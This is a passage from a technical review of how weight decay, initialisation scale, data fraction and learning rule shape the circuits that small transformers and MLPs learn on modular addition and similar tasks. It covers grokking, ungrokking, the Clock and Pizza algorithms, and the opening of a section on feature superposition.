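In the experiments described so far, larger initial weights mostly delayed generalisation. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the scale of the initial weights can also change what a transformer finally learns. Their task used four symbols, which stood for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Each input contained a number followed by two of these symbols, along with some irrelevant numbers. The transformer had to apply the two operations to the number in order.

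For 14 of the 16 possible pairs of symbols, the training answers were correct. For "subtract 2, subtract 8", Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained the network to subtract 6 instead of 10. They left the reversed pair, "subtract 8, subtract 2", out of training and used it as the test. If the number is 50, a network that has learned the separate operations answers 40, while one that treats the reversed pair like the pair it has seen answers 44.

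They drew the starting weights of each layer from a normal distribution with standard deviation

d_in^(−γ)

where d_in is the number of inputs to the layer. A larger γ therefore means smaller weights. For a layer with 400 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.05 and γ = 0.8 gives 0.008. Small weights led to composition (40) and larger ones to copying the reversed pair (44). In deep networks, even larger weights led to failure on pairs that had been in the training set. For each random start, the researchers trained with nine learning rates and reported the highest accuracy for each type of answer, so the results show what a well-chosen learning rate can achieve.

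They also looked inside two-layer networks of both kinds:

- In the memorising network (γ = 0.5), the first attention layer merged the two symbols before the number was involved. A pair and its reverse ended up with almost the same representation, so the network could not tell them apart.
- In the composing network (γ = 0.8), the first layer copied the number to the position of each symbol, and the second layer combined the results. The embeddings arranged the numbers in order, and many neurons in the first attention layer had nearly parallel weights.

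The composing network looks simpler and more readable, but the evidence for this is attention patterns and similarities between vectors, which is weaker than evidence from a deletion test. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend on the unseen pair with the larger GPT-2 architecture. On three further language and reasoning datasets, small initial weights with strong decay beat large initial weights with weak decay, but these comparisons can't separate the two effects. A follow-up by the same group, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025), warns that settings that favour composition may make a network worse at memorising.

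Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, found that smaller initial weights are not always better. Ali trained two-layer transformers to compose pairs of fixed shufflings of 16 symbols and tested them on unseen pairs. The best starting scales were 0.8 to 1.1 times the common default of 1/√d_in. All 12 random starts reached at least 84% accuracy at 1.1 times the default, but only 8 of 12 got above 50% at 0.5 times.

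Ali's explanation is that composition needs a signal to pass through two sets of weights, so its initial growth rate is proportional to the square of the scale. Halving the scale makes this initial growth four times slower, and training may end before composition develops. The results of Zhang and colleagues are compatible with this because, although their small weights were about 0.17 on Ali's scale, they trained for about 92,000 updates, compared with Ali's 15,000.

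Ali also reports that without weight decay, accuracy stayed at chance at every scale, and that weight decay of λ = 0.001 raised it to 90% at the best scale. The size of this effect is puzzling because, with the learning rate and update rule that Ali gives, this decay would shrink the weights by less than 5% over the whole run.

### The scale of one layer relative to another

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that initialisation determines which mechanism a network learns. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers, a task for which one attention layer is enough. All the networks sorted perfectly, but when the researchers removed the second attention layer, each network's accuracy either stayed at 100% or fell to about zero. Some networks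 had learned to sort with one attention layer and others with both.

When the initial weights in both layers had a standard deviation of 0.01, 26 of 100 networks used both layers. All of them did when the second layer's standard deviation was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights receives larger gradients and develops structure first. If the first layer solves the task early, little gradient remains to train the second.

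The two solutions could not be told apart by their accuracy on lists of the training length, but only the two-layer solution kept working on longer lists. It was also more selective. Each of its attention layers gave noticeable weight to about 1.5 numbers at a time, compared with 3.6 in the one-layer solution. For finding the smallest number in a list, however, the one-layer solution generalised better to longer lists, so using more of the network is not an advantage in itself.

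### Does a smaller start give a cleaner circuit?

Most of the studies that varied the initial scale did not measure the resulting circuit.

| Study | What the researchers examined besides loss and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | weight norm |
| Zhu and colleagues | nothing inside the network |
| Lyu and colleagues | on modular addition, nothing inside the network |
| Kumar and colleagues | match between features and task in small models; only learning curves for the transformer |
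| Ali | how strongly a few directions dominate the weight matrices |
| Zhang and colleagues | attention patterns, embeddings and similarity between neurons |
| Gatmiry and colleagues | attention, with deletion and intervention tests |

Salah and Yevick (2025) come closest to answering this question for modular addition in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*. They trained a network with one hidden layer on half of the addition table modulo 53, using AdamW with λ = 1. When they multiplied the initial weights by α, the delay before generalisation grew almost in proportion to α. This is much faster than the logarithmic growth the theory predicts, but the theory does not cover AdamW. The values in the trained embeddings formed two peaks, near −0.4 and +0.4, at every scale tested.

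Clean waves would produce two peaks in a histogram of embedding values, because a sine wave spends most of its cycle near its extremes. So with strong weight decay, α may affect when the circuit forms more than it affects the circuit's final form. But the histogram ignores the order of the values, so it cannot show how many frequencies the network uses or whether its answers depend on them.

None of these studies varied α in the standard recipe and then measured the Gini coefficient or deleted the key frequencies. If the logarithmic formula held there, a tenfold larger initial scale would use about 2.3 of the run's forty decay times, leaving plenty of time for weight decay to erase the difference. With λ = 0.01 and the same number of updates, the run would last only 0.4 decay times, so the final circuit could still depend heavily on the initial scale. If the initial scale is very small, weight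 decay may remove a circuit's paths before they can grow.

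## How much data does a clean circuit need?

A memorising circuit has to store every training answer, so each additional example makes it larger. A circuit that computes sums gives the right answer for a new pair without changing. With enough examples, computing should therefore need smaller weights than memorising, and weight decay should favour it. Nanda and colleagues suggested this as an informal explanation of grokking, and Varma and colleagues developed it into a theory with testable predictions about small datasets.

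### The critical dataset size

Let P again be the weight norm that a circuit needs to produce logits of a given average size. Suppose a network fits D training pairs and then receives one more. If it already answers the new pair correctly, the same weights still work and P stays the same. If it answers wrongly, it needs extra weight to correct the answer, and P rises. A generalising circuit never has to pay this extra cost, whereas a memorising circuit pays it for nearly every new pair. P_gen is therefore constant, while P_mem grows with D. For a handful of examples memorising is cheaper. The critical dataset size, D_crit, is the point where the two circuits cost the same:

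P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

The strength of weight decay, λ, cancels out of this comparison. If both circuits produce the same logits on the training pairs, they have the same cross-entropy, so the choice between them depends only on whether (λ/2)·P_mem² is larger than (λ/2)·P_gen², and changing λ scales both sides equally. λ should therefore affect how long a network takes to generalise, but not how much data it needs. Stronger decay leads to smaller logits, so the argument assumes that the circuit that is more efficient at one logit size is also more efficient at others.

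Near the threshold, the simplified model of Varma and colleagues can produce a mixture of both circuits. If the number of "layers", κ, is below 2, their strengths are in the ratio

w_gen / w_mem = (P_mem / P_gen)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

With κ = 1.2, as in the paper's simulation, the exponent is 3. A memorising circuit that needs 10% more norm than the generalising one is then about three quarters as strong.

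### Ungrokking: taking data away

If the theory is right, a network that has generalised should go back to memorising when most of its training data is removed. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect before they observed it, and called it ungrokking. They trained one-layer transformers on the complete table for addition modulo 113, then continued training on a small part of that table. The smaller set contains no new examples that could overwrite what the network has learned.

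The experiment used seven training-set sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten random starts for each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy fell sharply on the smallest sets. The drop came within a narrow range of sizes, and the curves for different values of λ almost coincided. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, and for most of them λ again made no difference to where the drop came.

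This is a strong test because the network has already learned the generalising circuit before the dataset shrinks, so difficulty finding the circuit can't explain why the network stops using it.

### Semi-grokking: training near the threshold

Varma and colleagues also trained 200 networks from random weights, ten for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, which the paper calls semi-grokking; one settled at 83%. Many others spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy before generalising completely.

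A run with 1,532 pairs, or 12% of the table, shows how slow this can be. Test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as the weight norm suddenly fell. The researchers suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the Fourier circuit. They picked this run by hand, so it may not be typical.

The threshold also depends on the network's initial weights. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned the algorithm kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. On the reduced datasets, training loss was also lower when networks started from the generalising circuit than when they started from random weights. So at some dataset sizes, the generalising circuit is the better solution but training rarely finds it. Varma and colleagues call D_crit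 "an oversimplified concept" for this reason.

An experiment with a teacher network supports this. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained transformers on 20% of the table modulo 107, and none generalised within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. Networks trained on the same share of the table generalised quickly when they were also trained to match the output probabilities of a network that had already learned addition modulo 113. This shows that a network can reach a generalising solution from 20% of the pairs with extra guidance. It doesn't show that 20% is enough for ordinary training, because the teacher's probabilities contain more information than the answers alone.

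### Data fraction and modulus

Nanda and colleagues varied the data fraction in their standard recipe and repeated some runs with other moduli. The number of training pairs per answer is the data fraction times the modulus, so the same fraction gives more pairs per answer when the modulus is larger.

| Modulus | λ | Data fraction | Training pairs | Pairs per answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
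| 53 | 1 | 30% | 843 | 16 | no generalisation |
| 53 | 5 | 30% | 843 | 16 | grokking |
| 113 | 1 | 10% | 1,277 | 11 | no generalisation in 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 1 | 20% | 2,554 | 23 | no generalisation in 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 1 | 30 to 50% | 3,831 to 6,385 | 34 to 57 | grokking, sooner with more data |
| 113 | 1 | 60% and above | 7,661 or more | 68 or more | immediate generalisation |
| 401 | 1 | 5% and 10% | 8,040 and 16,080 | 20 and 40 | no generalisation |
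| 401 | 1 | 20% and 30% | 32,160 and 48,240 | 80 and 120 | immediate generalisation |

Training on 20% of all pairs is too little for modulus 113 but more than enough for modulus 401. Gromov also found that the critical fraction falls as the modulus grows. This fits a proof in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) about two-layer networks with a squared activation. While such a network trains lazily, with its features barely changing, it needs a constant share of all p² pairs, whatever the modulus p. Once it learns features, a smaller share can be enough.

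A larger modulus does not in itself make the task easier. Ootani trained a tiny transformer to compute a·b + c·d from four digits, so there were always 10,000 possible inputs. With modulus 7, all three networks generalised from 10% of them, but with modulus 10 the threshold for generalising was between 20% and 40%. When the number of inputs is fixed, a larger modulus means more possible answers and fewer examples of each.

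The failures at 10 and 20% in the table may not be permanent. Those runs lasted 40,000 epochs, or 40 decay times, whereas the run with 12% of the data needed 18,000 decay times. In the early experiments on permutations, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the wait by 40 to 50%. If the same rate held here, a network that needs 10,000 epochs at 30% would need roughly 300,000 to 600,000 at 20%, and 4 to 15 million at 12%, where the actual run took 18 million.

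Some results do not fit this estimate. Zhu and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They report that networks trained on 2,000 pairs reached perfect test accuracy after about 3,500 steps, while those trained on 1,000 or 1,500 pairs stayed below 50%. It is unclear why their networks were so much faster, since the architecture and weight decay were similar. With much more data, generalising took about 500 steps, roughly as long as memorising.

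The same researchers found no such sharp threshold on text. With enlarged starting weights, cutting the Yelp review training data to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%. On film reviews, larger models needed more data to generalise well. The researchers measured only accuracy, so these results are not evidence about circuits.

### Why did modulus 53 need stronger decay?

In the runs with modulus 53, only the stronger decay led to generalisation, although in theory λ does not affect the threshold. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a small table needs stronger decay, but this doesn't resolve the conflict with the theory, because under the theory stronger decay multiplies the weight penalty on both circuits by the same factor and so can't change which circuit has the smaller penalty.

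Limited training time could explain the difference. A run of 40,000 epochs lasts 40 decay times at λ = 1 and 200 at λ = 5. If these networks need 100 decay times to generalise, only those with λ = 5 will do so before the run ends. They could plausibly need that long, because they have 16 examples per answer, fewer than the networks with modulus 113 that failed at 20%.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from a different architecture. At λ = 1, its MLPs did generalise with modulus 53, and also with modulus 59 when trained on 30% of the table. Weight decay of λ = 1 is therefore not always too weak for small tables.

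Their main experiment also shows that a network that is slow to generalise can easily look like one that never will. They held each network's weight norm at a fixed multiple of the norm at which it would normally generalise. With modulus 59, the median time to generalise was 1,492 steps at 0.85 times that norm and 27,925 steps at 1.3 times. At the higher norm, none of the 16 networks generalised within 20,000 steps, but at least 12 did within 30,000. Over most of this range, the time to generalise grew exponentially with the norm. Stronger weight decay also lowers the norm at which networks generalise when their norm isn't held fixed (63 at λ = 0.3, 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3), so raising λ from 1 to 5 could shorten the wait more than fivefold.

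Training time could therefore reconcile the modulus-53 result with the theory, but this is unproven. One test is to continue the λ = 1 runs to 200,000 epochs. Another, based on the ungrokking method, is to take a network that has generalised at λ = 5 and continue training it at λ = 1 on the same 843 pairs. If it keeps its test accuracy, the original λ = 1 networks probably needed more training. If it goes back to memorising, the threshold depends on λ, at least for small tables.

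### Does more data make the circuit cleaner?

Every one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on at least 40% of the possible input pairs learned the Fourier algorithm. The table shows one run for each data fraction. Its last column gives the share of the variation that a single wave in a + b explains, averaged over the directions that the output weights read from the neurons.

| Data fraction | Gini, embedding | Gini, output weights | Key frequencies | Logit variance explained | Neuron variance explained |
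|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 4 | 94.9% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 5 | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| 60% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 4 | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 3 | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 2 | 63.9% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.88 | 4 | 98.6% | 98.7% |

Apart from the 80% run, the circuits look somewhat cleaner from 60% upwards. But the five networks trained on 30% of the table don't fit a steady trend, at least in the last column, where their averages are all between 96 and 98%. The averages at 40 and 50% are lower, but the spread between directions is very large, so a few badly fitted directions may explain them. With a single run per fraction, ordinary variation between random starts could produce most of the pattern.

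The cosine formula probably fits the 80% run poorly because the analysis missed a key frequency. The network is unlikely to have used only the two frequencies the analysis found, 38 and 41. If both count equally, the right answer scores 2 and the closest wrong answer 1.85. With a gap that small, each cosine would have to be multiplied by about 100 to reach the network's test loss of 6 × 10⁻⁷, compared with about 6 for the five frequencies of the main network. Weight decay discourages such large logits. If a frequency is missing, 63.9% understates how clean the circuit is. Deleting other frequencies from this network's logits would show whether the analysis missed one.

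More data clearly helps in one way near the threshold, by reducing what remains of the memorising circuit. In the ungrokking runs of Varma and colleagues, the ratio of the Fourier circuit's logit to the memorising circuit's rose steadily over six orders of magnitude as the dataset grew. Far above the threshold, there is little memorisation left to remove, and the remaining differences between circuits have other causes.

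### A delay needs scarce data, but a clean circuit does not

The networks trained on 60 to 90% of the table generalised without a delay and still learned sparse Fourier circuits. Grokking requires a dataset small enough to memorise quickly but large enough for the generalising circuit to eventually replace memorisation, whereas a clean circuit can form even when the dataset is too large for grokking.

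Nanda and colleagues separated the two effects most clearly on tasks with almost unlimited data. They trained a one-layer transformer to add random five-digit numbers, with new examples at every step. There are ten billion possible pairs, so pairs almost never repeated. Training and test loss fell together, in several sudden drops as the network learned different digits of the answer. When the researchers limited the training set to 700 examples, the network memorised them first and generalised later.

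The same happened when a two-layer transformer had to predict repeated sequences. With fresh data, the loss dropped sharply as the network formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find where the current symbol appeared earlier and predict whatever followed it. With only 512 examples, the network grokked. A circuit can therefore form suddenly without a memorising phase before it.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also found its single-frequency neurons in networks trained on the complete table. The researchers preferred this because training was more stable and the results were easier to interpret. But a complete table leaves no unseen pairs to test on, so a network could reach perfect accuracy by storing all the answers. Only an analysis of its weights and activations can show whether it computes the sums instead.

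## Do the settings decide which algorithm a network learns?

Networks with equally good test accuracy may use different algorithms. They may also share an algorithm and differ only in how many neurons and frequencies it uses and how much else the weights contain.

The best-known evidence that networks can learn different algorithms comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the table for addition modulo 59, using AdamW with λ = 2 for 20,000 epochs, which is forty decay times, as in the standard recipe. Some networks had ordinary attention, whose strength depends on the input. In others, they fixed every attention weight at 1, so the attention layer could only add the two embeddings.

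### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues call the Fourier algorithm of Nanda's networks the Clock. On a circle where each step turns by an angle w, it multiplies the coordinates of a and b and gives a candidate answer c the logit

cos(w(a+b−c))

The Pizza algorithm uses the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which requires only addition. On a twelve-hour clock face with each hour h at 30h degrees, 8 and 5 sit at 240 and 150 degrees, and their midpoint lies at 195 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The numbers 10 and 3 also add up to one o'clock. Their midpoint lies at 15 degrees, and doubling gives 30 again. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices.

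In general, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The network then has to double the angle t = w(a+b)/2. It can do so without multiplying, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides never differ by more than 0.17, and a pair of neurons that replace negative values with zero can compute an absolute value. In one network that the researchers traced weight by weight, 44 neurons shared this job for a single circle and reproduced the wave closely. The final logit is

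|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the algorithm's weakness. On the clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10.

Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is 1 if the responses always point in the same direction, as they must when the network uses only the sum of the embeddings. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answers' logits among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by their spread over all pairs. A low value means that the difference between the inputs largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts.

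| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three strongest circles in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers kept a single circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 75%.

With that single circle, the network's accuracy was only 32.8%. It therefore runs several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm, and pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. The network also had three backup circles, on which pairs that are opposite on a main circle sit close together. Removing all three backups from the finished network lowered its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Removing just one from a network after 600 epochs of training lowered accuracy by 1.8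 points. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay prunes the backups once the main circles work well enough, but they did not test this by varying λ.

### Attention strength and width

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different proportions of the two kinds of attention. At width 128 (the number of values passing between layers), networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, with a clear transition between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. At width 1,024, the researchers found one network that learned the Pizza even with fully ordinary attention, though it took several tries. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable while each attention weight remains a single number. Networks near the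 transition may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

These comparisons leave out most of the networks. Among transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings that counted as circular. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and their algorithms are unknown. However, the test for circularity was strict. It required each of the four strongest directions in the embedding to be almost a pure wave, and a network with two equally strong circles could fail because the analysis can blend them.

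Attention strength and width are features of the architecture. Zhong and colleagues kept λ, the data fraction and training length fixed in these experiments, so they did not show that changing any of those settings can make a network learn the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock algorithm.

### One algorithm at a higher level?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. Each remainder narrows down the candidates until only one is left. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

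A neuron with a suitable frequency can compute something similar. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, a wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds the same way to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, a set called a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 has no exact cosets of this kind, but a neuron still responds only to numbers on one arc of its circle, a set McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to an arc, and with several frequencies only the right answer lies near the middle of every arc.

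A few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues modelled the logits as a sum of m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. They proved that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies satisfy the condition, which is close to the three to five in Nanda's networks. Squaring the modulus only doubles the requirement to eight. In the trained networks, too, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

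The researchers also tested the description by replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. The networks kept 100% accuracy across most of the learning rates and weight decays tested. In the first layer, a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* was enough for every architecture. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

One of their experiments bears on why some networks use every frequency and others only a handful. MLPs with one hidden layer and no embedding used all the available frequencies, while adding a trainable embedding sharply reduced the number. This supports the conjecture that a shared embedding makes it easier to reuse frequencies. But adding a second hidden layer instead had the same effect, so sharing can't be the whole reason, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know what causes the change.

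### Where the two views conflict

McCracken's account is compatible with Zhong's because it describes a template without specifying how a network combines the two numbers. Both groups agree that the networks place numbers on circles and add up evidence from several frequencies. The template would fit almost any network built from a few waves, so finding that two networks fit it does not show that they perform the same operations.

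Seven months later, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim that the Clock, as Zhong defined it, does not arise in practice. If attention multiplied the coordinates, its output would place each pair on a circle according to a + b, whereas if it added them, the pairs would fill a disc, as in the Pizza. The researchers downloaded one of Zhong's Clock networks and examined the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in those inputs, and the pairs filled a disc.

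They then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which input pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. In networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention, a was usually close to b in this pair, and the two distributions were nearly identical. MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together behaved very differently.

Researchers disagree about what attention does, and the evidence is mixed. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated gradient symmetricity for their own networks, it differed strongly between the two kinds of attention, although some individual networks overlapped. They also found a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks that respond directly to a + b, and concluded that attention acts as a weak form of multiplication. Their training also differed from Zhong's, using Adam instead of AdamW, 90% of the table, small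 batches and far weaker decay. Their λ and learning rate differed between the two kinds of attention, so these runs don't isolate the effect of attention.

The results would be consistent if a network with ordinary attention mostly adds the embeddings and multiplies them a little. The product could be too small to show up in the two main directions but still affect the logits. Deleting it from one of Zhong's Clock networks would show whether the network's answers depend on it.

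### What varies between random starts

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of universality in networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition and the composition of permutations. Strong universality means that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, while weak universality means that they share a general method but differ in the details. They trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random starts each. All the networks fitted the same matrix-multiplication method as the main permutation network, but they used different representations.

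The order in which networks learned representations also varied across 50 further runs on permutations of five objects. Most networks learned two representations. The most common were the sign representation, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. One six-dimensional representation never appeared. Networks usually learned the sign representation first, although it cannot identify a permutation on its own. In the main network, it appeared around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, even though they had more weights.

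Efficiency doesn't fully explain these preferences. Multiplying the standard representation by the sign gives another four-dimensional representation, and Chughtai and colleagues report that it performs better for the same weight norm. The networks still learned it less often than the standard one, so weight decay doesn't simply select the most efficient circuit. The starting weights probably matter here too, as they do for the competing frequencies in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*.

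Researchers disagree even about the shared method. McCracken and colleagues point out that Stander and colleagues later reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. So when two groups report different algorithms, the difference may come from their analyses rather than from the networks.

### The same algorithm in 154 neurons or 254

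In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and trained on 60% of the table modulo 31. The usual rule was Adam with weight decay of 0.001 included in the gradient. The modified rule rescaled the gradients in the first hidden layer so that every neuron's gradient had the same length, but left their directions unchanged.

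To measure how many neurons a circuit uses, they took the size a of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed

(Σa)² / Σa²

which equals the number of neurons if all contribute equally. The result was 154 with the usual rule and 254 with equal gradients. We can call the two circuits concentrated and distributed.

The concentrated and distributed networks appear to use the same algorithm. A formula made of waves in a + b − c, fitted to the logits on training pairs, correctly classified every held-out pair in both kinds of network. Adding Pizza terms barely improved the fit. But the waves explained only 57% of the logit variance in the concentrated networks and 42% in the distributed ones, compared with 95% in Nanda's main network, so the formula leaves much of what these networks compute undescribed. The experiment is also a weak test of whether a learning rule could switch a network between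 the Clock and the Pizza, because the networks received their two inputs side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that this design gives un-Pizza-like scores anyway.

The concentration came from how weight decay enters Adam's update. Because Adam rescales the gradient and the decay term together, a neuron with a small gradient still receives a full-sized step, and most of that step shrinks its weights. When Sager and colleagues left the gradients alone and rescaled only each neuron's decay, they got the same distributed circuit. With AdamW, the circuit was already spread over about 91% of the neurons. Similarly, in a language model with 30 million weights, the older form of decay left 24% of MLP units nearly unused, compared with 0.9% under AdamW.

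Ordinary tuning had little effect on the share of neurons in use. Across three learning rates and two values of λ, the usual rule kept the equivalent of 53 to 63% of the neurons in use. The share stayed at about 60% when the initialisation scale varied from 0.5 to 4, and when training ran for 200,000 epochs instead of 20,000.

### Readability against robustness

Sager and colleagues then deleted neurons from the first hidden layer without retraining.

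| | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy before deletion | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Neurons removable by greedy pruning with accuracy still at 90% | 191 | 160 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy still at 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

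Greedy deletion, which removes the neuron whose loss does the most damage at each step, broke the concentrated circuit after 23 neurons and the distributed one after 61. The concentrated circuit is therefore more fragile, but it gives a researcher less to explain. After greedy pruning, 65 neurons are enough to perform the task, compared with 96 in the distributed network. The unused neurons also help with further learning, since removing them before training on subtraction nearly doubled the time the concentrated network needed to learn it.

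A smaller circuit isn't more readable in every respect. In the distributed networks, a neuron's strongest frequency held 88% of the power in its input weights on average, compared with 67% in the concentrated ones. The nearly unused neurons may have lowered the second figure. The distributed circuit has more parts, but they are closer to pure waves on average. It also relies on more frequencies. With only the six strongest input frequencies left, the distributed networks reached 69% accuracy, while the concentrated ones reached 86%.

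Deletion tests are harder to interpret in a distributed circuit, because removing one neuron has little effect even if that neuron takes part in the computation. The number of neurons in a circuit also depends on the learning rule, so the size of a circuit in one trained network is weak evidence of how many neurons the task requires.

### What each setting changes

The table covers differences between networks that generalise. "Algorithm" means experiments have found that the networks perform different computations. "Tidiness" means they perform the same computation, but in some networks it is more spread out or more mixed with other material. "Timing" means the only known difference is how long the networks take to generalise.

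| Setting | What varying it has changed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of weight decay, λ | Tidiness | In Wang and colleagues' networks, a memorising circuit survived at λ = 0.0001 and was gone at 0.0005 |
| Decay inside or outside Adam's division | Tidiness | Sager and colleagues found many more unused neurons with decay inside |
| Initialisation scale | Timing on modular addition; algorithm on some other tasks | Zhang and colleagues on composing operations, Gatmiry and colleagues on sorting |
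| Data fraction | Tidiness near the minimum; timing above it | Varma and colleagues found less memorisation left over as the dataset grew |
| Training length | Tidiness; algorithm in one case | Nanda and colleagues' cleanup phase; in Singh and colleagues' transformers, stored answers replaced in-context learning |
| Random start | Which frequencies or representations appear; algorithm on sorting | Chughtai and colleagues; Gatmiry and colleagues |
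| Dropout instead of weight decay | Tidiness | Nanda and colleagues' dropout networks had less sparse embeddings |
| Attention strength and width | Algorithm, but disputed | Zhong and colleagues, against Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Trainable embedding or extra layer | Tidiness | McCracken and colleagues found far fewer frequencies with either |
| Learning rule | Tidiness | Sager and colleagues found 154 or 254 effective neurons |

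## Does weight decay make features less entangled?

The networks described so far had more dimensions than their circuits needed. The main network of Nanda and colleagues, for example, had 512 neurons but needed only ten directions for its five frequencies. A network trained on text, by contrast, must represent far more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Even after weight decay has removed a memorising circuit, the remaining parts may be hard to separate because they share directions.

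In this line of research, a feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". The network represents each feature as a direction, and a layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A layer with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to each other, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions overlap. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that reading off one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present.

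Superposition differs from polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes makes neurons polysemantic without making the features overlap. Rotation also leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so in a layer without an activation function, the squared penalty doesn't favour aligning features with neurons. It can only affect the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them.

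### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network that shows superposition. Its input x lists the strengths of n features, most of them zero. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. W contains one vector Wᵢ for each feature, and the network uses this vector both to store the feature and to read it back. Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is the sum of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ over all features j, plus the bias bᵢ. The term with j = i is the signal, and the other terms in the sum are interference.

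Three features can fit into two dimensions as vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees, which gives each pair a dot product of −½. With all biases at 0, if only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three sums are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, a perfect reconstruction. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the sums are ½, ½ and −1, so both features come out at half strength.

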